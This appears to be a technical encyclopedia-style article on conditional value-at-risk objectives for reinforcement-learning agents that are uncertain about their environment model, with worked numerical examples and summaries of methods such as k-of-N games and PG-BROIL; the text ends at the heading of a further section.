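# Conditional value-at-risk over posterior distributions of environment models

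## Three ways to be cautious about an uncertain model

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a risk measure from finance that averages the worst few per cent of a distribution of outcomes. Reinforcement learning and planning study how an agent should choose a sequence of actions to collect reward. Researchers in these fields have borrowed CVaR for agents that are unsure how their environment works and hold a probability distribution over the possibilities. An ordinary Bayesian agent picks the behaviour with the best average over all the possible environments, while a cautious one picks the behaviour with the best average over the worst part of the distribution. The two agents agree if that part is the whole distribution. If it is very small, the cautious agent plans for the worst environment it thinks possible, as "robust" planning methods do.

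The definition of conditional value-at-risk does not specify which distribution the tail belongs to. An episode can go badly because the agent was wrong about its environment or because of bad luck, and a criterion can include either or both. Researchers have proposed three answers, and "the worst 10 per cent" means something different under each.

### Planning without knowing the model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of an environment that responds to actions. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The return R is the sum of the rewards in the episode. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what the agent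 has seen so far.

An environment model m is a complete guess at the transition probabilities and rewards. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each model a probability b(m). After a history h of states and actions, it uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior b(m | h), which is proportional to b(m) times the probability of h under m. This posterior is the prior for the next update.

*Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) works through a small example from a textbook by DeGroot, restated here in terms of a coin. A statistician knows that the coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3 and has to find out which. Each bias is one environment model. She can toss the coin for a fee of 1, or stop and name the bias, and a wrong answer costs 10. Suppose she starts at even odds. If she answers at once, she is wrong half the time, and her expected return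 is −5. If she tosses once and names the bias that fits the result, she is wrong a third of the time, and her expected return is −1 − 10/3, about −4.33. A second toss would cost more than it saves.

What she should answer depends on the toss she saw, and a plain MDP state ("she has not answered yet") does not record it. The Bayes-adaptive MDP repairs this by putting the history into the state. As Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the state becomes a pair (s, h), the rewards stay as they were, and the transition probabilities are averages over the posterior:

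P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σₘ b(m | h) · P(s′ | s, a, m)

Summing the models' transition probabilities, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the history (an integral if there is a continuum of models), gives an MDP over histories with known transition probabilities. Uncertainty about the model becomes randomness in the next state, and learning becomes part of the dynamics. A policy that maximises expected return in this MDP is Bayes-optimal. It gives up reward for information only when the information is expected to recover at least that much reward later in the episode. The drawback is that the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

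Treating uncertainty about the model as if it were chance within a single model does no harm to an agent that cares only about averages, but it may harm one that cares about tails, because the two kinds of uncertainty behave differently. Model uncertainty, which many papers call epistemic, is not knowing which model is true, and data reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains even when the model is known. For example, a thousand tosses of a coin will reveal its bias, but the next toss will still be unpredictable.

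### The average of the worst part

Take a random quantity X that the agent wants to be large, and a tail fraction ε between 0 and 1. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the cut-off of the worst ε share:

VaR_ε(X) = the smallest z with P(X ≤ z) ≥ ε

CVaR averages these cut-offs over the whole tail:

CVaR_ε(X) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε VaR_u(X) du

At ε = 1, CVaR is the mean of X, and as ε goes to 0 it approaches the worst possible value. If X has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the mean of X given that X is at or below its VaR.

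Suppose three models have posterior probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and let X be a policy's expected return under the true model. A bold policy has expected returns of −10, 4 and 10 under the three models, and a cautious policy has expected returns of 2, 3 and 4.

| Policy | Mean (ε = 1) | CVaR at ε = 0.4 | CVaR at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6.2 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Cautious | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2 |

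At ε = 0.1, the tail contains only the model with probability 0.1. At ε = 0.4, it also includes the model with probability 0.3, so the bold policy scores (0.1 × (−10) + 0.3 × 4) / 0.4 = 0.5 and the cautious one scores (0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3) / 0.4 = 2.75. The cautious policy scores higher until ε = 0.55, above which the bold policy does.

Both tail fractions in the table end exactly at a boundary between two models. With ε = 0.2, the tail includes all of the worst model's probability and a third of the next model's, so the bold policy scores (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 4) / 0.2 = −3. Averaging all outcomes at or below the VaR, which is 4, would wrongly give 0.5. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) warn against this mistake in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. In their similar example, with six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12, CVaR averages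 the three worst losses, with half weight on the third. The distinction matters for posteriors because in practice an agent nearly always represents its posterior by a finite list of models.

To compute CVaR from the definition one has to find the VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round that. Turned from losses to rewards, their threshold form is

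CVaR_ε(X) = sup over z of { z − (1/ε) E[(z − X)⁺] }

where (y)⁺ means y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Pick a threshold z, take credit for z, then pay 1/ε for every unit of average shortfall below it. Raising z a little gains that little and costs P(X < z)/ε times as much, so raising it pays until a share ε of the probability lies below. The best z is therefore the VaR, which comes out of the calculation for free. For the bold policy at ε = 0.4, a threshold of 0 gives 0 − 1/0.4 = −2.5. A threshold of 4 gives 4 − 1.4/0.4 = 0.5, the right answer, and so does anything from 4 to 10, because exactly 0.4 of the probability lies below. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the formula for continuous distributions. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete ones.

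The other standard form looks quite different:

CVaR_ε(X) = min over w of E[w · X], subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/ε and E[w] = 1

Here an imagined adversary reweights the outcomes to make the mean as low as possible, and CVaR is that lowest mean. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/ε, and the probabilities must still sum to 1. At ε = 0.4 the limit is a factor of 2.5. Against the bold policy, the adversary raises 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.3 to 0.75, which uses up all the probability, and the mean is again 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 4 = 0.5. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) states both forms for rewards; they are equal by convex duality. The reweighting form also shows that a policy with a good CVaR over models has a good mean return even if the posterior is wrong, as long as the posterior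 understates no model's probability by more than a factor of 1/ε.

### Three objectives

**The model-tail objective** averages out chance within each model and then takes the tail over models:

max over π of CVaR_ε( E[R | m, π] ), with m ~ b

The bold and cautious policies got their scores this way. In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) argue for this objective because the belief over models is the source of error. One model in fact has probability 1, so almost any belief is wrong, but they assume that the randomness within each model is well understood. Bäuerle and Rieder reach the same criterion from the Ellsberg experiment. Most people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix, which suggests that they treat ignorance and chance differently.

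*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines a "Bayesian epistemic CVaR" of the same kind, but its printed formula for the VaR contains an error. The formula uses the models under which the policy earns at least z, when it should use those under which the policy earns at most z. The tail consists of the models that are worst for the policy being evaluated, however likely they are, so the paper's description of the objective as performance on the least likely models is also inaccurate. Another policy may have a different tail.

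**The total-return objective** takes the tail of the return itself:

max over π of CVaR_ε( R ), with m ~ b and R ~ (m, π)

Rigter and colleagues give the example of a taxi's navigation system. The route through the city centre is fastest on average. Occasionally, though, a bad traffic day (model uncertainty) and a run of red lights (chance) combine to make the journey very long, and the passenger does not care how much each contributed to the delay.

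These two objectives differ on a known fair bet. Suppose the agent is certain of the model, which pays +10 or −10 with equal probability. The expected return under that model is 0, so the model-tail value is 0 at every ε. The total-return value at ε = 0.5 is −10, because the worst half of the distribution is the loss. An agent with the model-tail objective is indifferent to the bet, while one with the total-return objective declines it at any ε below 1.

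In the reweighting picture, the adversary in the model-tail problem can change only the probabilities of models, and here it has nothing to change. In the total-return problem, it can also change the transition probabilities. Rigter and colleagues prove that, along any history, the model's reweighting factor multiplied by those of all the transitions cannot exceed 1/ε. For any given policy, the total-return value is therefore never higher than the model-tail value.

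Which of the two is right seems to depend on how often the agent will act in the same environment. Over thousands of episodes, luck within the model averages out, but the error from using a wrong model persists. However, Sharma and colleagues motivate their work with the treatment of a single patient in a single episode, and bad luck hurts that patient as much as a bad model does. They argue that chance is well characterised, which is a reason to trust the numbers but does not justify being indifferent to the outcome.

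**The nested objective** takes a tail over models at every step, using the posterior the agent has by then:

V_t(s, b) = max over a of CVaR_ε( E[ r + V_{t+1}(s′, b′) | m, s, a ] ), with m ~ b

where r is the reward of the step and b′ is the posterior after the agent has seen the result. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, propose it for the sake of time consistency. A policy that maximises a single CVaR at the outset can look wrong to the same agent halfway through, because new information changes which outcomes make up the tail. In the nested form each step's value builds on the next step's value, so the plan made at the start stays optimal later on. Two recent variants show how much room the recursion leaves. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the posterior from the start of an episode throughout that episode's planning,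 and *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) replaces CVaR with a quantile.

The fair bet is worth 0 under the nested objective too, since chance within a model still averages out at each step. The nested and model-tail objectives differ when the agent is uncertain about more than one thing. Suppose an agent must cross two bridges, each independently rotten with posterior probability 0.1, and crossing a rotten bridge gives a reward of −10. With ε = 0.1, the worst tenth of the posterior consists of probability 0.01 that both bridges are rotten and 0.09 that one is, so the model-tail value is (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × (−10)) / 0.1 = −11. The nested value is −20, because at each bridge the agent considers only the worst tenth for that bridge, in which it is rotten. The agent therefore plans as if both bridges are rotten,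 even though it gives that a probability of only 0.01.

Nesting can be less cautious than the model-tail objective. Lin and colleagues derive an inequality by which nesting always adds caution, but they compare it with a single-tail benchmark that averages the later steps over the updated posterior, not model by model. Suppose a prize is worth 1 under a good model and 0 under a bad one, the two models are equally likely, and ε = 0.5. The model-tail value is 0. Now suppose the agent first sees a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and has no decisions to make. After good news, the agent gives the bad model a probability of 0.2, so the tail value of the prize is (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.6. After bad news, the tail value is 0. Good news has a probability of 0.2 under the bad model, so the nested value is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is higher than the model-tail value of 0.

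### Fixing the threshold

The threshold form makes the total-return objective much easier than it looks. Substitute it in, and the problem has two maximisations, one over policies and one over z. Their order does not matter:

max over π of CVaR_ε(R) = sup over z of { z − (1/ε) · min over π of E[(z − R)⁺] }

With z fixed, the remaining problem is to minimise the expected value of a cost that depends only on the final return. This is ordinary planning with one extra piece of state, as Bäuerle and Ott prove for the total cost of a known MDP in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. In terms of rewards and without discounting, the agent starts with the threshold z and subtracts each reward it receives. The final cost is whatever remains of the threshold, if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The agent needs to remember only the state and the remaining threshold. Since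 the Bayes-adaptive MDP is itself an MDP with known probabilities, the same argument covers an unknown model, with the posterior as a further part of the state.

The extra variable makes the agent's behaviour depend on whether it can still reach the threshold. An agent that can no longer reach it is penalised for every unit of shortfall, so it maximises its average return from there on. An agent that is sure to clear it will have no shortfall whatever it does, so the objective no longer affects its choices. For a fixed z, the agent also doesn't need to randomise, because an ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

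The search over z is one-dimensional, but it can have several local peaks because the best policy changes with z. The remaining threshold is also a continuous variable, even when the original problem is finite, and Hau and colleagues note that many researchers have considered the method inefficient for that reason. They confirm that tracking the threshold is correct, but say that a popular alternative, which tracks the risk level, is not. The threshold method is still in use. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), for example, builds on an MDP that tracks accumulated cost.

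The same substitution in the model-tail objective gives, for a fixed z, the problem of minimising

Σₘ b(m) · ( z − E[R | m, π] )⁺

and here the method breaks down. The positive part now sits outside the expectation within a model. No single episode has a cost of this form, because one episode yields one return and the formula needs the average return of the policy under m. Good luck in one branch of a model can make up for bad luck in another branch of the same model, so the right action in one branch depends on what happens in branches the agent will never see.

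For example, let z be 0, let models 1 and 2 be equally likely, and suppose a fair coin is tossed. After tails, the agent chooses between action A, which pays 0 under model 1 and −10 under model 2, and action B, which pays −10 under model 1 and 0 under model 2. If heads pays 10 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, B is best. Model 1 then averages (10 − 10)/2 = 0 and model 2 averages 0, so neither falls short of z, whereas under A model 2 averages −5. If heads instead pays 10 under model 2 and 0 under model 1, A is best. After tails, the agent faces the same prospects in both cases, yet its best action differs. Backward induction fails here because it works out the best action at each point from what can still happen. In the total-return problem, the payment after heads doesn't affect the choice after tails.

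The nested objective also has the positive part outside the expectation within a model, as Lin and colleagues' recursion shows. It can still be computed recursively because each step has its own threshold and depends only on the next step's value, which the recursion has already computed.

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, in the reweighting form of the model-tail objective, the agent and the adversary can move in either order without changing the value, under continuity and compactness conditions. The optimal cautious policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for some more pessimistic prior. This caution can make information more valuable. Suppose the statistician gives the 1/3 bias a probability of only 0.1. If she cares about the average, she answers "2/3" at once, for an expected return of −1. At ε = 0.2, the adversary may raise that probability to as much as 0.5, which lowers the expected return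 of answering at once to −5. Tossing once and following the result has an expected return of −4.33 under either bias, so she now tosses before answering.

There isn't always an optimal deterministic policy, although Bäuerle and Rieder state that there is. Suppose the statistician starts at even odds and cannot toss the coin, with ε at 0.5 or below. Either fixed answer has a model-tail value of −10, while answering at random has a value of −5 because it gives −5 under both biases. Their proof shows only that each fixed answer ties with the random one under the pessimistic prior. But once she commits to an answer, the adversary can shift all the weight to the bias that makes it wrong.

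### Whose α?

With α set to 0.1, CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes in Rigter and colleagues' paper but the worst nine tenths, which is nearly the mean, in Lin and colleagues' paper. The convention mostly depends on whether outcomes are losses or rewards. Work in the finance tradition measures losses, so the worst outcomes are the highest values, and it quotes a confidence level such as 0.95, while work that maximises reward tends to quote the tail fraction. The finance convention also appears in learning theory, where *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies it to regret, the reward a learner gives up by not knowing the best policy from the start. Sarykalin and colleagues mix the two conventions in one paper, defining CVaR for losses as an average over the top 1 − α but then presenting as equivalent a formula that averages the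 VaR from 0 to α.

| Work | Symbol | Outcome | Tail fraction ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β | loss | 1 − β |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | α | loss | 1 − α |
| Bäuerle and Ott | τ | cost | 1 − τ |
| Bäuerle and Rieder | γ | cost | 1 − γ |
| Lin and colleagues | α | cost | 1 − α |
| *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* | α | regret | 1 − α |
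| Sharma and colleagues | α | reward | α |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | α | reward | α |
| Rigter and colleagues | α | reward | α |
| Hau and colleagues | α | reward | α |

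## One fixed policy: percentile criteria, k-of-N sampling and uncertain rewards

The simplest way to use the model-tail objective is to choose one policy using one posterior and run it without replanning. Researchers first used a percentile for this problem instead of a tail average. Percentiles are hard to optimise, which explains much of the later interest in CVaR.

### Guaranteeing a percentile

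Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, choose a policy π together with a guaranteed return y:

max over π and y of y, subject to P( E[R | m, π] ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε, with m ~ b

With ε = 0.05, the policy's expected return is at least y with posterior probability 95 per cent. For a given policy, the largest such y is the VaR of its expected return, apart from ties at the boundary. This value is useful in itself because, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out, it is a high-confidence lower bound on the true return.

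However, a percentile does not depend on how bad the excluded models are. The bold policy of the previous section had expected returns of −10, 4 and 10 under models with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the cautious one had 2, 3 and 4. At ε = 0.2 the bold policy guarantees 4 and the cautious one guarantees 3, so the percentile criterion picks the bold policy. It would still do so if the −10 were −1,000. CVaR at the same level picks the cautious policy, because its CVaR is 2.5 and the bold policy's is −3.

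Allowing the agent to exclude some models also makes the problem hard. Suppose three reward functions are equally likely and the agent chooses once among three actions. Each action gives a reward of 0 under the reward function with the same number and 1 under the other two. At ε = 0.4 the agent may exclude one reward function, so each action on its own guarantees 1. An equal mixture of actions 1 and 2 guarantees only 0.5, and an equal mixture of all three guarantees 2/3. The best policies are therefore separate local maxima, and in general an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at a local maximum that is not the best one. With N models, an algorithm may have to search over which εN of them to exclude, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with N. Delage and Mannor proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance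 in time polynomial in its size.

CVaR has a single peak in this example. Each action alone has a CVaR of 1/6, and mixing all three equally gives 2/3, the maximum. CVaR is a concave function of the mixing probabilities, so repeated small improvements lead to the best mixture from any starting point.

The percentile problem becomes manageable when the transition probabilities are known and the rewards have a Gaussian posterior. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted if later rewards are. The expected return under a reward function r is the sum of u(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, or u·r for short. If r is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then u·r is Gaussian too, and its ε-quantile is

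u·μ − q √(uᵀΣu)

where q depends only on ε and is 1.28 at ε = 0.1. For ε up to 0.5 this expression is concave in u, and maximising it is a second-order cone program, a standard kind of convex problem. The choice between VaR and CVaR hardly matters here, because CVaR has the same form with a larger q, about 1.75 at ε = 0.1. The policy with the best CVaR at ε = 0.1 is therefore the one with the best 4th percentile.

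For unknown transition probabilities, Delage and Mannor assume an independent Dirichlet posterior for each state and action, the usual result of counting observed transitions. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, summarise their result as showing that, given enough observations, a policy that maximises an approximation of the mean return over the posterior is also close to optimal for the percentile. This is because the ε-quantile of any distribution lies at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations below its mean, which is 3 at ε = 0.1, and the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n when the agent has n observations of every state and action. The same bound holds for CVaR. This case is therefore tractable because the data have already removed most of the model uncertainty, so the result is of little use to an agent with good reason to be cautious.

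Another approach is to build an "ambiguity set" of models that contains most of the posterior probability, then plan for the worst model in the set. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* does this. The computation is fast if the set is rectangular, meaning that each state and action has its own set of transition probabilities, but the answer can be far too pessimistic. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a one-step example with three outcomes, whose returns are 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and a Dirichlet posterior with parameters 10, 10 and 1. The mean return is 0.19. At ε = 0.2, the exact VaR is 0.15 and the exact CVaR is 0.10, but the worst model in an ambiguity set built for the same confidence level gives 0.025. The set is wide mostly because the split between the two good outcomes is uncertain, even though that split has no effect on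 the return.

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the distributional assumptions and work with a finite list of models. They write the percentile problem as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each model that records whether the guarantee covers it, and apply it to stocking relief supplies for slow disasters such as famines. They also point out that when the transition probabilities are uncertain, finding a single rule from states to actions that works across several models is NP-hard even if the goal is only the best average, a difficulty that switching to CVaR does not remove.

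### Drawing N models and keeping the worst k

Chen and Bowling allow any posterior that they can sample from, and change the objective instead. They describe an objective by the weight it gives to each percentile of a policy's expected return over models. The mean weights all percentiles equally, VaR puts all the weight on one, and CVaR spreads it evenly over the worst fraction ε. They prove that an algorithm can approximate the best policy in polynomial time if the weight never rises from a worse percentile to a better one and changes smoothly apart from a limited number of jumps. If transitions are uncertain, this result assumes a fixed horizon. CVaR meets the condition on the weights, but VaR does not. They conjecture that some form of this condition is also necessary.

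Their algorithm solves a game called k-of-N:

1. Chance draws N models from the posterior.
2. An adversary who knows the agent's policy keeps the k models under which its expected return is lowest.
3. Chance picks one of those k at random.
4. The agent plays an episode in that model. It sees the states it passes through but not which model it is in.

A policy's value in this game is the average of its k worst expected returns among N sampled models. A model at percentile η contributes only if fewer than k of the other N − 1 models are worse, so its weight is

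w(η) = (N/k) · P(fewer than k of the other N − 1 models are worse) = (N/k) · (1 − I_η(k, N − k))

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. With k = N = 1 the weight is 1 everywhere and the game's value is the mean. If N grows while k/N stays at ε, the share of sampled models that are worse than percentile η settles at η. The weight then tends to 1/ε below ε and 0 above it, which is CVaR.

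For finite N the game is more optimistic than CVaR. The weight never exceeds N/k = 1/ε, so the CVaR adversary could choose the same weighting, but it usually has a worse one available. For the bold policy at ε = 0.2, CVaR is −3. The 10-of-50 game gives −2.98, but the 1-of-5 game gives −1.27, because a sample of five models often contains none of the worst kind.

Backward induction does not work for the model-tail objective, so Chen and Bowling solve the game by repeated play. Once the adversary has chosen, the agent faces an ordinary expected return, and the adversary chooses again after each change of policy. They use a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method known from computer poker. For each action at each decision point, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much more the agent would have earned by taking that action than by following its current policy. It weights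 each addition to the total by how likely the sampled model is to lead to that decision point. The next policy picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. Each round draws N new models, evaluates the current policy on all of them, sorts the results, picks one of the k worst models at random and updates the totals under it. Sorting the results gives the adversary's best reply, so the algorithm does not need to store a strategy for the adversary.

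With high probability, the policy from a randomly chosen round is within a chosen error of the best one. The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the error and with the square of the number of decision points, and the second factor is the bigger obstacle. If only the rewards are uncertain and the agent does not observe them while acting, the history carries no information about the model, so a decision point is just a state and a time step. If the transitions are uncertain, the history does carry information, and every history is its own decision point. A problem with 9 states, 3 actions and 3 steps has 27 decision points when only the rewards are uncertain and 6,813 when the transitions are. With 10 steps, there would be about 70 trillion histories, so the polynomial-time result is only useful for short problems. Chen and Bowling are thinking of medical trials such as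 CATIE and STAR*D, which involve two or three treatment decisions. The result is compatible with the NP-hardness that Meraklı and Küçükyavuz describe because the policies here may depend on the whole history. They are fixed in that the agent computes them once, but the actions they choose can depend on what the agent observes.

The 9-state problem in Chen and Bowling's experiment is a simplified version of diabetes management. Each state combines one of three blood glucose levels with one of three meal sizes, the actions are insulin doses, and the three steps are the meals of one day. Rewards have normal distributions. Transitions have Dirichlet distributions whose parameters share a random multiplier between 1 and 5, drawn once per patient to represent differences in patients' responses to insulin. The shared multiplier makes the uncertainty in different states dependent, which Delage and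 Mannor's Dirichlet result does not allow. Chen and Bowling computed policies for the 1-of-1, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 games, along with the best policy for the average model, and tested them on over 10,000 sampled models.

They report the results as curves. The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies did better than the 1-of-1 policy at the low percentiles and worse at the high ones. Although both have k/N = 0.2, they behaved quite differently. The 10-of-50 policy did worse than the 1-of-5 policy under good models and slightly better in the worst fifth, because 10-of-50 puts 89 per cent of its weight on the worst fifth of models and 1-of-5 puts only 67 per cent there.

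The policy for the average model was worse than the 1-of-1 policy at almost every percentile. Averaging the models first is a mistake even for a risk-neutral agent. If a machine's daily survival probability is unknown but the same every day, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the machine survives two days with probability 1/2, but the average model gives 1/4. So some of the improvement over standard practice in this experiment came from using the posterior properly rather than from caution.

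*Learning to Be Cautious* later applied the k-of-N game to larger problems. It combines k-of-N regret minimisation with an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement represents model uncertainty. Its tasks range from one-step choices with an obviously safe action to a gridworld driving problem in which acting cautiously requires planning over several steps.

### A linear program for uncertain rewards

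If the transition probabilities are known, sampling games are unnecessary. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) studies an agent that learns from demonstrations. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so the agent uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to draw N samples r₁, …, r_N from a posterior over reward functions. It observes no rewards while acting, and the posterior does not change.

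The derivation starts from the visit frequencies u(s, a). They determine the policy, which takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u(s, a′) over all actions a′. A set of nonnegative numbers is a possible set of visit frequencies exactly when the visits to each state add up:

Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) · u(s, a), for every state s′

Here p₀ is the distribution of the starting state and γ is the discount factor. These constraints are linear, and so is the expected return u·rᵢ. In the threshold form of CVaR, the only nonlinear part is the shortfall (z − u·rᵢ)⁺. Brown and colleagues replace it with a new variable xᵢ that must be at least z − u·rᵢ and at least 0:

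max over u, z and x of z − (1/(εN)) Σᵢ xᵢ, subject to xᵢ ≥ z − u·rᵢ, xᵢ ≥ 0, u ≥ 0 and the visit constraints

Since the objective penalizes xᵢ, the optimal xᵢ is the smallest value the constraints allow, which is the shortfall. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. In the earlier example with three actions, the program's solution is the equal mixture. The "standard form" in the paper's appendix mistakenly adds the shortfall term instead of subtracting it, so the objective as written has no upper limit.

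The method depends on known transitions, because the same policy produces different visit frequencies under different transition models. With several models, the program would need a separate u for each and a constraint that they all come from one policy. That constraint multiplies unknowns together, so the problem is no longer linear.

Brown and colleagues maximise λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR, so λ = 0 gives the pure model-tail objective. This mixture satisfies Chen and Bowling's condition because it gives every percentile a weight of λ and those in the worst ε an extra (1 − λ)/ε.

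One of their two tests is a machine replacement problem with four states of wear and 2,000 sampled reward functions. In each state, the choice is between replacing parts and doing nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0 and ε = 0.01, it always replaces parts in the most worn state and sometimes in the two states before it. The tail consists of only 20 sampled reward functions, so the exact replacement probabilities may depend partly on which ones were drawn.

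The other test compares the method with two existing ones in a small gridworld. A demonstration shows the agent avoiding red cells but doesn't show how bad they are, and the agent may start in places the demonstration never visited. At ε = 0.05, again with 2,000 samples, Brown and colleagues' policies had both a higher mean and a higher CVaR than those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, and LPAL, which plans for the worst possible reward function. The comparison favours their method, because they scored all the policies under the posterior that their own program optimises.

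The pure CVaR policy took a shortcut through a red cell because some reward functions in the posterior penalize white cells nearly as heavily as red ones, which makes a long detour the worse choice. When Brown and colleagues instead applied CVaR to the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return, the policy with λ = 0 avoided red completely. The demonstrator visited only white cells, so penalties on white cells lower both returns, while penalties on red cells can lower only the agent's. Whether a cautious agent enters unfamiliar territory can therefore depend on the baseline used to measure its losses.

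The program took about two minutes on a laptop to solve a gridworld with 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues contrast this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size, but that method solves a different problem, in which the model is known and the risk comes from chance within it.

### Policy gradients

A linear program needs a list of states and known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL, which trains a neural network policy by trial and error. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and collects a batch of rollouts. It scores every rollout under all N reward functions, which gives an estimate vᵢ of the policy's expected return under each. The best threshold z* is always one of the vᵢ, so the algorithm just tries them all.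 It then changes the policy in the direction

(1/ε) Σᵢ b(rᵢ) · 1[vᵢ ≤ z*] · ∇vᵢ

where the indicator 1[·] is 1 for reward functions in the tail and 0 for the rest, and ∇vᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient under rᵢ. Scoring a rollout under more reward functions takes computation but no further interaction with the environment, which is usually the bottleneck.

The formula is slightly wrong for a finite list of reward functions because it counts the one at the threshold in full, a mistake that Sarykalin and colleagues warn against. The error is negligible with thousands of equally likely samples, but it matters for short lists. One experiment, a version of the CartPole balancing task, uses seven equally likely reward functions. At ε = 0.05, the formula would give the CVaR term almost three times its proper size, which would shift the balance between CVaR and the mean.

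Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other imitation methods on three tasks, using only three to five pairs of ranked demonstrations per task. In TrashBot, a robot collects litter and should avoid a grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target, and the demonstrations never enter a region that may be harmful. The third task is the Atari game Boxing.

| Task | ε | λ | Measure | Best of the other five | PG-BROIL |
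|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 0.05 | 0.8 | Litter collected | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot | 0.05 | 0.8 | Steps in grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher | 0.1 | 0.15 | Steps at target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher | 0.1 | 0.15 | Steps in uncertain region | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 0.3 | Hits scored minus hits taken | 1.7 | 23.9 |

The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior in the same way but maximises mean return. In Reacher it spent 13.5 steps per episode in the uncertain region, against 1.7 for PG-BROIL, and reached the target about as well. In TrashBot it collected 1.6 pieces of litter, because its average reward function valued being in the white area about as much as picking up litter. Many individual reward functions in the posterior penalised the white area, so a policy that also had to do well under those could not succeed by staying there.

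These results favour some caution over none, but they provide little evidence about CVaR alone. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best λ they found, and no result in the table uses λ = 0, which would be CVaR alone. Even λ = 0.8 is more cautious than it looks, because at ε = 0.05 it puts 24 per cent of the weight on the worst 5 per cent of reward functions.

Pure CVaR (λ = 0) was also the hardest objective to train. In a navigation task, a robot could cut through a region whose effect on its reward was +40 or +50 with probability 0.7, nothing with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each. (The paper's printed reward formula reverses the sign of this effect.) The average effect is +5, so a robot that maximised the mean drove straight through, and robots trained with a lower λ increasingly went round. But the policy trained with λ = 0 was no better than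 the one trained with λ = 0.2 on either the mean or CVaR, and worse on at least one of them, so training did not find the best policy for that objective. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is the indicator, which abruptly switches reward functions in and out of the gradient. They got similar results with the entropic risk measure, which has no such jumps, so the indicator may not be the whole explanation.

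Old rollouts can be scored under new reward functions because a reward function doesn't affect where the agent goes. Since a transition model does affect this, an agent uncertain about transitions needs separate rollouts from each model it considers. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) study this harder case with the same kind of mixed objective. Like the methods in this section, theirs applies the risk measure once to the whole problem, whereas earlier "soft-robust" methods built caution into each step of dynamic programming.

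## EPOpt: training on the worst tenth of simulated robots

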